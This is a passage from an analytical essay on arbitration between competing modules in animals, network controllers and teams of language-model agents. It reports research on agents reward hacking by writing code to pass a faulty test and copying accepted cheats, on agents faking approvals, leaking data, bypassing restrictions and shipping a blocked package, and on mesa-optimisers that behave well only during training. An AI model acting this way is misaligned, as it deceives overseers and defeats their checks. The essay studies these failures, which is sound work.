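| Steps spent walking, if each change takes 5 | 95 | 15 |

The last two entries in the order assume that the bonus ends when a need reaches zero. Otherwise the feeding module would still bid 3 at zero hunger, beating a thirst of 2.5, and the animal would keep eating.

Walking can also cancel the benefit of eating and drinking if the needs keep growing. Suppose both rise by 0.1 with every step. Without the bonus, the animal takes a bite, walks five steps, takes a sip and walks five steps back. Each need has fallen by 1 and risen by 1, so the animal is as hungry and thirsty as when it started, and the cycle repeats forever. The animal is in deadlock even though it never stops moving. Either module alone would have satisfied its need in about ten mouthfuls.

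A persistence bonus can't fix every case of dithering. The robot with a model of the basal ganglia had built-in persistence but still switched back and forth when every bid was too high.

### What persistence costs

The same bonus can delay an escape. If hunger is 8, the feeding module bids 11 with its bonus. If the escape module then bids 10, the animal takes two more bites before it flees, whereas without the bonus it would flee at once. Giving a module the same bonus against every competitor is therefore a poor design.

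A simple alternative is to apply the bonus only when choosing between feeding and drinking. The escape module can then interrupt either as easily as before. But it will also interrupt them whenever it gives a false alarm, and each interrupted meal means another walk back to the bush. The right amount of persistence against escape therefore depends on how often alarms are false and how much harm a late response does.

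Mice seem to avoid this problem. *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks* reports that hungry mice looking for food in the presence of a predator quickly began to search and eat less, by an amount that depended on the level of threat. Cells that respond to danger also suppressed cells that respond to hunger. Danger may therefore lower the hunger bid directly instead of competing with it. If no arbiter controls that suppression, it is a bypass that helps the animal survive.

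### Hungry and thirsty mice

The mice that chose between food and water, described at the start, also show how persistence works in a brain. In 22 sessions with 15 mice, Richman and colleagues held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts. When the mouse smelled a particular odour, its first lick determined whether it got food or water.

The run lengths fitted a simple rule in which the mouse has about a 6 per cent chance of switching after each choice, giving an average run of about 16 choices. With a fixed persistence bonus, each run would instead end when the other need was greater by a set amount. In the mice, the balance of needs changed only the odds of switching, and the chance of repeating the last choice generally stayed above 80 per cent even when the other need was greater.

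A mouse could switch just by licking the other way, so the effort of walking does not explain the persistence. Mice that moved freely and had to run across a chamber to collect each reward also made the same choice many times in a row.

Richman and colleagues then used light to switch on thirst neurons in hungry mice for ten seconds at a time. Sometimes a mouse switched from food to water and sometimes it kept choosing food, so a sudden increase in one need did not reliably change what the mouse chose. When it did switch, it tended to keep choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off, so the effect on its choices lasted longer than the increase in need.

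Activity in about a fifth of the recorded neurons also predicted the mouse's next choice before the mouse could act on it. This activity occurred in the second before the odour, when the mouse could not know whether a reward was about to become available. These neurons were spread across many regions, and no region stood out as controlling the switches, although the probes reached only a small part of the brain.

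Their model treats the state of the brain as a ball on a landscape with a hollow for each need. The greater the need, the deeper its hollow. Random noise shakes the ball, which usually stays in one hollow for a while and then crosses suddenly into another. If the noise is too strong, the ball crosses constantly and the animal dithers. If the noise is too weak, the ball stays in one hollow and the animal ignores its other need. Unlike the persistence bonus, noise breaks ties and eventually ends every run.

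The model predicted that a mouse made to wait longer between choices would be more likely to switch, even if its needs had not changed. The data fit this prediction, though with a lot of scatter. Brain activity also became a poorer guide to the next choice just before a switch, as one would expect if the ball were near the ridge between two hollows. These two results are stronger evidence for the model than its close match to the mice's choices, because the researchers had fitted three of its parameters to those choices.

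### Two controllers on a 5G network

In the examples so far, the modules competed for one body. Two controllers can also work against each other by adjusting different settings of a shared system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) studied this in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, using a test 5G network with a simulated radio link. Their concern is networks run by AI agents from different companies, but they gave both controllers simple fixed rules so that any trouble would come from the interaction rather than from complicated decision-making.

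The network divides its capacity into 51 resource blocks. One controller protects traffic that needs short delays. When the delay exceeds 18 milliseconds, it raises that traffic's quota by two blocks. The other saves energy. When the network uses less than 72 per cent of its available capacity, this controller lowers the cap on total capacity by two blocks. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the network scales them all down.

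These rules can create a loop. The first controller raises the quota to shorten the delay, which leaves spare capacity. The second lowers the cap to remove that spare capacity. The delay then grows again, and the first controller raises the quota again. Neither has any information about the other. Each acts every five seconds, but a change takes about seven seconds to show up in its measurements, so it may repeat a step before it can detect the effect of the last one. Lag had a similar effect on the robot that swung from wall to wall in a narrow corridor.

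Hashemi Natanzi and Tang added an arbiter called AURA, which admits a proposed change only if it passes three tests:

- **Feasibility:** the quotas must fit under the cap, the cap must not exceed the network's capacity, and the protected traffic must keep a minimum quota.
- **Dwell time:** nobody may have changed the same setting in the last eight seconds.
- **Deadband:** the change must be at least one block.

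If proposals conflict, those that protect the promised delay come first and those that save energy come last. The dwell time is a form of persistence, since it keeps each setting fixed for a while. It is slightly longer than the delay in the loop, so a controller can measure the effect of one change before any controller makes another. It has the usual drawback that even an urgent change may have to wait eight seconds.

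Each run lasted six minutes and included two periods of heavy traffic, and there were five runs of each arrangement.

| | No controllers | Delay controller only | Both, no arbiter | Both, with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the cap after the first 40 seconds, in blocks | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Movement of the cap from the second busy period on, in blocks | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Time the other traffic was below its minimum speed | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
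| Time the protected traffic was over its delay limit | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

AURA kept the cap almost still and nearly eliminated the starvation of the other traffic. The evidence that the two controllers were in conflict is less convincing. From the second busy period on, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs without an arbiter, so the problem came back in only three of them. The delay controller can't change the cap, so the cap was bound to stay still when that controller ran alone. There was no run with only the energy controller, and that comparison is needed because the energy controller might have moved the cap just as much by itself.

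The starvation was worst when the delay controller ran alone and took capacity from everyone else, so the conflict did not cause it either. AURA prevented the starvation, but so did switching both controllers off.

The paper's two proofs are only sketches. According to the first, the controllers will swing back and forth without an arbiter if each reacts strongly enough to the other. With the settings used, the swings should have been at least four blocks, but from the second busy period on, they were that large in only one run in five. According to the second proof, the network settles once AURA is in place because each admitted change brings it closer to its goals. That reasoning works only while the traffic stays the same, since a new busy period can undo earlier progress.

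The proof also relies on the dwell time, but of the 548 proposals that AURA rejected, only 11 came too soon after another change. The other 537 failed the feasibility test. The deadband never rejected a proposal, because the controllers always moved in steps of two blocks.

The protected traffic exceeded its delay limit more often with AURA than in any other arrangement. The simulated radio link caused long delays under every arrangement, so the high overall rate of violations means little. But AURA also left the delay controller little room to act. The network settled with quotas of about 26 and 18 blocks, which filled the cap of 44. The delay controller could not raise its quota, and the energy controller could not lower the cap without cutting into the quotas. Stopping the switching had brought both controllers close to a standstill. This is a general risk with safety filters that can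 only refuse, and with agents whose parts can veto each other.

The standstill was probably not a deadlock over the delay itself, because the delay controller had barely improved the delay when running alone. Nor does the standstill fully explain the worse result. When Hashemi Natanzi and Tang fixed the settings at 26, 18 and 44 and switched the controllers off, the delay was over the limit 87 per cent of the time, about six percentage points less than with AURA running. Some of that gap could be chance, because they ran each arrangement only five times. They propose letting a controller combine a larger quota and a higher cap in one request, which would pass the feasibility test, but they have not yet tried it.

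## Do teams of language-model agents fail in the same ways?

Teams of language-model agents can fail through capture, bypass and deadlock, but many of their failures are of other kinds. These other failures arise because a coordinator has to assign work and read reports as well as choose between proposals.

A language-model agent plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and plans again. In a typical team, a coordinator agent splits a task into parts and gives each part to a worker, which may be another copy of the same model. The workers report back in text, and the coordinator or a separate judge model decides which results to use.

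For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of companies. They found that coding tools already worked this way in mid-2026, but that other teams of agents designed to coordinate were rare. In a customer-service system, for example, a router agent might pass a query to a specialist, but often only one agent was active at a time.

### What replaces salience

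A robot's arbiter can compare two numbers, but a coordinator of language-model agents has to judge prose, and it may favour a well-written report even if the work behind it is poor. It may also count votes when several workers propose the same thing, or go by how confident each worker claims to be. None of these methods necessarily puts the proposals on a common scale. One worker's "90 per cent sure" may mean less than another's "70 per cent", just as Q-values from separately trained modules may be in different units.

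*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which such signals misled a team. Neither required any agent to exaggerate on purpose. In one, agents criticised each other's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

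### Lists of failures

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues published a list of team failures that many later studies have used. Six expert annotators examined seven popular systems for building agent teams, on more than 200 tasks, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the team, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. "Misalignment" here means that the agents misunderstand or ignore each other, not that they have harmful goals. The annotators' agreement score was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

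*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies this list to newer models. It classifies 32.3 per cent of failures as misalignment between agents. That total includes failing to ask for clarification (6.8 per cent), restarting a conversation (2.2 per cent) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9 per cent). Only the last of these three looks like a possible sign of capture.

Incorrect checking was the failure that best separated bad runs from good ones. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. Repeating a step was common in both, appearing in 71 per cent of failed runs and 59 per cent of successful ones, so it is often part of exploring a problem rather than a sign of deadlock.

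Counts like these are rough when a model labels the failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that judge models sometimes gave different causes for a team's failure, even with the same inputs and definitions. Failed runs also often finish without an error message, so the judge has to infer the cause from the text.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each had private documents, tools and instructions. They recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents shared a goal in 374 scenarios, and in the rest their interests partly or wholly conflicted. Software tagged events in the records, and the researchers then grouped the failures and checked the important ones against logs of what each agent had done.

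They identified 20 kinds of failure, which they grouped by the part of the interaction that broke down. If we sort them by the tests for capture, bypass and deadlock instead, the closest matches are:

| Closest match | Kinds of failure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Noticing a contradiction but acting as if it weren't there; claiming an action or approval that never happened; following a private instruction against the evidence; colluding against the rules | 4 |
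| Bypass | Dropping or changing a limit when passing on work; disclosing private information; looking for a way round a restriction; acting on an approval that is no longer valid | 4 |
| Deadlock | Asking for information repeatedly without using the answers | 1 |
| None of these | Contacting nobody; contacting a peer only if the task names what it holds; overlooking one's own capability; asking a peer about material it doesn't have; finishing before replies arrive; calling a document unavailable without asking for it; filing records that disagree; losing track of who authorised an action; never rechecking a claim; treating a report of evidence as the evidence; missing an obvious conclusion | 11 |

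More than half of the kinds therefore fit none of the three. This count doesn't show how often each kind occurs, because Shekkizhar and colleagues make no claims about rates. Some of the sorting is debatable. The last three items in the table could count as capture if they repeatedly lead the team to accept the same agent's false claims, which would leave eight kinds in the last group.

How a failure is classified can depend on the system's design. In one software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. If the security agent was supposed to decide what could ship, this was a bypass. But its message could not stop the release, so the release agent was in practice the arbiter, and it followed its private instructions over the evidence.

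### Information that never reaches the decision

Most of the failures in the last group leave the coordinator with missing or wrong information. In one legal scenario, the lead agent's memo listed an expert report as "not provided". Another agent had the report. The lead could have found that agent in a directory but contacted nobody. The memo still scored 0.75 out of 1, because the score measured the finished document and not how the team had worked.

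Lead agents contacted others mainly when the task specified what those agents held. Just listing them in a directory had little effect. A robot's arbiter doesn't have this problem, because its modules send it their bids automatically.

In another scenario, only one agent had access to the web. Its built-in browsing tool failed, so it told the others that it couldn't look anything up, and the team scored zero. A different agent in the same role used a shell command instead and found the answer. The first agent would have failed alone too, so this was an ordinary mistake that nobody corrected, rather than a deadlock.

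Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they checked facts only when the rules of the exchange required it. A worker can capture a coordinator that accepts whatever it reads by sending it false reports, whether or not the worker intends to. An arbiter that gives control to the more reliable module at least has a record of past results to check against.

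### Centralised and decentralised teams

A coordinator could catch its workers' mistakes, but passing everything through it takes time and effort. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving them all the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. A centralised team had a coordinator. In a decentralised team the agents debated each other, and in an independent team they worked separately before a program joined their answers. A hybrid team had a coordinator but let workers talk to each other.

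The study covered 260 combinations of model, task set and team design. These are the average results for five of the six task sets, with each team's score given as a change relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
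| Office work | 62.9% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

Financial analysis suited a team because one worker could read company filings while another read the news, but the steps in each Minecraft task had to be done in order. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every worker could already see. Only the third worker did anything necessary, and the messages used up much of the budget. The team divided the work badly, but this did not involve capture, bypass or deadlock.

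Across all the team designs and task sets, the average change in performance was −0.3 per cent. Adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind those of late 2026. If the pattern holds, teams will help on fewer tasks as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work came from coordination failures. The estimate was 17.2 times the single agent's for independent teams, 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 times for hybrids and 4.4 times for centralised teams. This seems to favour a coordinator that checks its workers, but the measure did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency. Teams also failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as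 the single agent.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) points the other way. It models an error as something that agents pick up from those they communicate with. At first, the number of agents affected grows by a factor of about

(1 − δ) + β × ρ

in each round, where β is the rate at which an error passes along a link, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ is a number that depends on the pattern of links. The error spreads if β × ρ is larger than δ.

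In the experiments, errors quickly spread throughout teams with a central hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. If agents copied errors at the same rate in both kinds of team, the opposite should happen. Suppose β is 0.2 and δ is 0.1. For a coordinator linked to four workers, ρ is 2 and the error grows by a factor of 1.3 per round. For five agents that all talk to each other, ρ is 4 and the factor is 1.7. The most likely explanation for the experimental result is that agents adopted errors more readily when they came through the hub.

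The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right. A coordinator can stop a worker's mistake if it checks the work, but it can also send its own mistake to every worker at once. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared central coordination with direct contact between agents as a team grew, and also found that neither was better overall.

### A judge that overruled strong majorities

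Even a judge with good information can make a decision worse. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had a model propose several actions at each step of a web task. Another model grouped proposals that meant the same thing. The agent then either took the action proposed most often or asked a judge to choose. The judge was the same model that had proposed the actions, with different instructions.

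They measured the strength of a majority by its margin, the share of votes for the most popular action minus the share for the runner-up. If nine out of ten proposals agree, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A six-to-four split has a margin of 0.2.

Lee and colleagues examined 495 runs with a judge. The agent succeeded in 46.9 per cent of runs in which the judge never overruled a majority with a margin above 0.7, and in 35.0 per cent of runs in which it overruled at least one such majority. The success rate was 36.6 per cent with one such override and 29.6 per cent with two or more. In one run, the judge rejected an action that nine of the ten proposals had favoured, and the task failed. From the logs, it appears that the rejected action would have led to success.

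These figures don't prove that the overrides caused all the extra failures. A longer run gives the judge more chances to overrule a majority, and a run that has already gone wrong may last longer. But Lee and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to call the judge only when the votes were split. With five proposals per step, the success rates were:

| Method | WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 300 tasks |
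|---|---|---|
| Most popular action | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| Judge at every step | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| Judge only for split votes, best setting | 47.9% | 32.0% |

Lee and colleagues chose the best settings after comparing results on these tasks, so the results for those settings slightly overstate how well the remedy works. Averaged over all the settings they tried on WebArena-Lite, the remedy's success rate was 45.6 per cent, still higher than the rate with a judge at every step. The remedy also used less computation, because it called the judge on about half of the steps.

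The judge's overrides were ordinary mistakes by an arbiter that intervened too often. They were not capture, because all the proposals came from one model with one goal and no module gained from the overrides. The margin gave the judge a measure of reliability, although it was based on agreement at that moment rather than on past accuracy.

Voting can also fail. When agents took the most popular action on Online-Mind2Web, success fell as the number of proposals grew, from 22.6 per cent with one proposal to 15.1 per cent with 20. Lee and colleagues suspect that differently worded versions of the same action split the vote. If so, a worse action could win because a better one was proposed in two wordings, which is another way for an irrelevant alternative to change the result.

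### How an accepted cheat spreads

Agreement is also a poor guide if the agents have copied one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code that singled out particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

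The study consisted of 17 experiments whose designs Vaid had fixed in advance, with 20,111 agents in total. In many of them, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each piece "accepted" or "rejected". The results below are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and come from several experiments:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
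|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The statement about acceptance was enough to make some agents start cheating. When Vaid added it to the instructions of agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when Vaid removed it from their instructions.

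An accepted cheat seems to spread for two reasons. The label suggests that cheating is allowed, and the code gives other agents a working method. Changing only the label had a large effect, which supports the first reason. But most agents also copied a cheat that the automatic check had labelled "rejected", which supports the second, because they could still see the method even though the label no longer suggested that cheating was allowed.

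The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers (34 per cent) who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. That is far below the 94 per cent who cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, so a reviewer may help a lot. But it is also close to the 33 per cent who cheated in another experiment before there was any cheat to see. Without a matching group who saw an empty record, we can't tell how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway.

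Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem no agents cheated, so the spread also depended on the task.

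Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 per cent if it was labelled "accepted". A note in the shared record had much less effect than a chat message. When an honest agent left a note explaining why it had stopped, 78 of 84 agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note.

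Cheating could carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The figure was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so replacing the agent removed most of the effect.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Models could not pass the visible tests honestly, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore show how readily cheating can spread once it starts, but they don't measure how often it starts in ordinary work.

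### A coordinator that only accepts or refuses

When a coordinator accepts any code that passes its visible tests and rejects the rest, a faulty test can lead to capture. The coordinator accepts code that cheats to pass the test and rejects honest work that fails it. A worker that cheats then has its code accepted more often than the user's goal warrants, even though every result passes through the coordinator.

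Hidden tests, which workers can't read, would prevent this, and Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes them. But if a refused cheat stays in the shared record, other workers can still copy it in the next round of proposals, even though the coordinator kept it out of the final product. This is a bypass by the criterion used for robots and animals, because the refusal did not block the route through the record. Removing refused work from the record might close that route, but nobody has tested this in Vaid's set-up.

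Rejecting honest work can also do harm. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. The agents had seen no cheating to copy, but they may have inferred from the failures alone that an honest solution would not pass.

Refusing also does little to fix missing information. The coordinator in the legal scenario could have refused a memo that called the expert report unavailable, but the worker would still have needed to find out who had the report. If the coordinator keeps refusing and the worker keeps asking the wrong agent, the team gets stuck in a loop. AURA, the arbiter that could only admit or reject changes to a 5G network, had a similar limit.

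The coordinator therefore also needs to be able to change the task. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent could report that the test was wrong, but the automatic check labelled everything that didn't pass as "rejected", including these reports. A coordinator that could read the report and correct the test would allow honest work to succeed. It would have to verify the report first, because a worker could call a test faulty to avoid a difficult problem.

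## Should the parts of an agent have different goals at all?

An agent would have fewer conflicts to settle if all its parts pursued the same goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that designers should aim for a unified system that does not work against itself. Subsystem alignment is their term for the problem of keeping the parts from working against the agent or each other. A real agent consists of parts, and may create new ones while it works on a problem, so some threats can come from within. Much of the theory of rational action instead treats an agent as an indivisible thing that acts on the world from outside.

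### The part that keeps score

Their first example is a deliberately crude agent with two parts. One part forms beliefs about the world and aims only for accuracy. The other chooses actions and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes too capable relative to the belief-forming part, it may raise its score by distorting the beliefs instead of improving the world. For example, a cleaning robot might cover its own camera so that the belief-forming part detects no dirt. The acting part would then be influencing the arbiter through its inputs, as in the bypasses described earlier.

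Demski and Garrabrant posted this argument online in 2018 as *Subsystem Alignment*. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he thought the example's bigger flaw was that the scorekeeper could not observe the agent's actions. If it had a record of them, it could find the moment when the robot covered the camera. That would catch obvious tricks, but a capable planner might find an action with a side effect the scorekeeper could not predict, such as a cleaning route that always leaves the camera facing a clean wall.

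Demski and Garrabrant therefore want agents to be robust to relative scale, meaning that their design does not rely on the parts being similarly powerful. Their example is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images, say, and another tries to tell them from real ones. If either gets too far ahead, training can fail because no useful signal is left to learn from.

A mismatch can do harm even if no part aims to deceive. Suppose an acting part examines many plans and carries out the one with the highest score. The scorekeeper is nearly always right, but now and then it gives a useless plan a higher score than any good plan can get. The chance that the agent ends up with a useless plan is then:

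| Plans examined | Scorekeeper wrong about 1 plan in 1,000 | Scorekeeper wrong about 1 plan in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

The scorekeeper in the middle column works as well in the last row as in the first. Only the acting part has improved, yet the agent has gone from almost always reliable to almost always wrong. Making the scorekeeper ten times as accurate helps only until the acting part searches ten times as many plans.

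Demski and Garrabrant do not think this weakness rules out a design, but they say its designer needs a strong reason to believe the parts are at the right scale. The designer can sometimes get that reason from measurement. For example, an engineer could check a sample of winning plans by hand and limit the search if too many were useless.

The opposite imbalance, in which a belief-forming part is too strong, might also be dangerous. When a reader asked how this could happen, Garrabrant described a part that briefly accepts less accurate beliefs to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control. It then uses that control to make the world more predictable, for instance by destroying anything surprising. Garrabrant called this scenario "pretty unrealistic" and thought an agent was much more likely to go off in some random direction than to have a built-in part seize power and pursue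 exactly the goal its programmers gave it. That weakens the case for this particular scenario, but a part that goes off in a random direction still has the wrong goal.

David Manheim, another reader, gave examples that don't require scheming. A self-driving car may be unsure whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles an hour usually injures or kills. A part whose only goal was accuracy would have a reason to find out by experiment. Similarly, a medical system could keep trying an uncertain treatment on patients to estimate its effects more precisely.

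### Why conflicting parts arise anyway

Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why someone might still build an agent whose parts conflict: subgoals, pointers and search.

Dividing a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to complete it. An agent that builds houses might create a part to work on the stairs, but if that part cares only about stairs, it may sacrifice the rest of the house to them. It should care about stairs as part of a house. But if it had the whole goal of building a good house, it would be a second house-builder, and dividing the task would have saved no work.

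Shah objected that this assumes the parts have long-term goals. A part can instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a limited set of actions, or using only familiar methods. When Shah writes a blog post, he just tries to write a good post, with little thought for how it serves any larger goal, but he does not go on polishing every sentence. The stair-builder could likewise be limited to one day, a fixed stack of timber and a marked-out stairwell. These limits would stop it from filling the house with stairs, though the stairs it built might still be bad.

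This is a good answer when a designer can set the limits. Demski and Garrabrant grant that subsystem alignment may not be very hard for parts that people design entirely or for subgoals that an AI sets explicitly. But the limits have to cover the right things. A time limit would not have stopped the cleaning robot's arm from blocking the doorway, because blocking it took only one push.

Pointers are a problem because a part that can't hold the whole goal needs a substitute for it, usually a measure of success. The agent needs the part to do the job, but the measure may reward the part for convincing the rest of the agent that it has. Eurisko's H59, which added its own name to other rules' discoveries, scored well on such a measure, as did the language-model agents that wrote code to pass a faulty test.

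A pseudonymous reader called nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models for a living, replied that engineers deal with this problem all the time and can usually limit the damage by restricting a part's output. One of nostalgebraist's models could only choose which items from a list to show a user, so even a superhuman intelligence in its place could do little harm. Manheim answered that a part without the full goal can't aim at the right thing, however clever or simple it is. Both points can be true, since restricting a part's output limits the harm from a wrong goal without correcting the goal.

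How much a narrow channel helps depends on how much power the arbiter gives to what modules send through it. In W-learning, each module's bid is a single number, yet a module that bids too high can take over the whole robot. Workers in a team of language-model agents have a much wider channel, because they write prose that others act on and code that others run.

Neither reply fully covers search. When designers don't know how to divide a problem any further, they often search a huge number of possible programs for one that performs well, as machine learning does. The program they find may itself search for ways to achieve some objective. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimiser. The designers didn't set its objective, so they didn't choose limits to go with it. The objective must have served the designers' goal in the cases they tested, or the search would have rejected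 it, but it will probably be something simpler. A search for a program that makes pizza might find one whose objective is to knead dough. The two goals lead to similar behaviour in training but may lead to different behaviour afterwards. A capable program might even detect that it is in training and behave well until training ends.

Testing can't always rule this out. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that should print 1 forever, where printing a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for an extremely long time and then print 0. To be certain about a program of length L by watching it run, we would have to wait as long as the longest such delay among all programs of that length, which grows faster with L than any computable function. But this is a worst case, for an observer who can't understand the code, and the problem might be easy when people can read it.

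### One learner for each need

Separate goals can also make an agent better at its overall task. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an animal-like agent on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. The agent had an internal level for each resource, like blood sugar or body water. Each level started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. It fell by 0.004 per step, or one unit every 250 steps if left alone, and rose when the agent stood near the matching resource. The agent had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn, and could observe only its internal levels and the nine squares around it.

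Dulberg and colleagues compared two designs. One was a single neural network that learned from a combined reward for all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one need, and an arbiter that added up their Q-values. Both designs had about 1.09 million parameters, received the same information and used a discount factor of 0.5, which the researchers chose because it suited the single network best.

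A learner usually has to make some random moves to discover what is worth doing. Both agents began by moving entirely at random and ended with 1 per cent random moves. The experiment varied how long this change took, from a single step to 10,000. The single network did better when the change took longer, while the modular agent did about equally well regardless. Even when the change took a single step, the modular agent kept its levels at least as close to their targets as the best single networks did.

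Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's choices help the others explore. When thirst drives the agent to water, the feeding module learns about a part of the grid it would never have chosen to visit. Exploration is then a by-product of conflict between modules, whereas an agent with a unified goal would need some other way to explore.

In another test, they fixed one level at 20 halfway through the agent's life and measured how well it maintained the other three. The modular agent coped, while the single network's other levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover. This looks like evidence that separate goals make an agent robust, but the reward formulas may explain much of it. Each agent was rewarded for reducing its "drive". For a module whose level was a distance d from its target, the drive was d². For the single network, it was

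√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

Suppose one need is 1 unit from its target and the others are satisfied. Correcting it reduces the drive by 1 under either formula. Once the fourth level is stuck at 20, d₄ is 15, and the same correction reduces the single network's drive from √50,626 to √50,625, or by about 0.002. The single network therefore got almost no reward for correcting the other needs, while the three modules responsible for them had the same rewards as before. A fairer comparison would reward the single network for reducing the sum of the four d² terms. The formula probably matters less for the exploration result, because no level was stuck so far from its target.

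A fuller version of the work, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that modular agents also did better in various other simulated environments and coped well as the number of needs increased. It attributed these advantages to exploration and to more efficient representations in the modules.

A simple arbiter that added up Q-values was enough to produce the benefit, but this depended on the modules' values being comparable and accurate. All four needs had the same target, starting level and drive formula, so their Q-values were on one scale, unlike those of the bunny's mismatched modules. The modules also had no way to act strategically, because each produced four numbers by a fixed learning rule and could alter the internal levels only by moving the agent. Their networks were the same size, so the experiment did not test robustness to differences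 in size.

The results are compatible with Demski and Garrabrant's argument. Each module's goal was part of the agent's overall goal, which was to satisfy all four needs, and the modules had too little power for their conflicts to do much damage.

### A committee that must agree

In 2019, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, proposed that many systems behave more like a committee that acts only by unanimous consent than like a decision-maker with one goal. Each member can veto any change that makes things worse by its own standards, so if the members disagree, the system stays as it is.

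The animal between the bush and the stream could have such a committee. The drinking module would veto every step towards the bush because it leads away from the water, and the feeding module would veto every step towards the stream. The animal would be deadlocked even if its needs were unequal, because the feeding module's veto would still hold when the animal was only mildly hungry and nearly dead of thirst.

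In return, unanimity needs no common currency, because each module compares options only by its own values. It also avoids the impossibility result for ideal arbiters, which assumes that the arbiter can rank every pair of actions. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up where it began with less money. A committee that requires unanimity can't do this, because each change it accepts leaves at least one member better off and none worse off.

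Such a committee has incomplete preferences, meaning that it does not rank some pairs of options. This is different from indifference, where making one option slightly better settles the choice. When the committee is split, a slight improvement usually leaves the veto in place.

Wentworth showed that any preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by a committee whose members must all agree, provided the preferences contain no cycles. A market is one such committee, since each trader refuses trades that would leave them worse off. What the market as a whole will accept depends on how wealth is divided among the traders. But the result concerns behaviour, so an agent can act like a committee of two without containing two modules.

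### Contracting into a single agent

Wentworth later changed position. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee would gain by making a contract that turns them into a single utility maximiser, an agent that scores every option on one scale and always prefers the higher score. Their example uses pizza toppings, but the same pattern of preferences can arise for the imaginary animal. Suppose its two modules value three places as follows:

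| Place | Feeding module | Drinking module |
|---|---|---|
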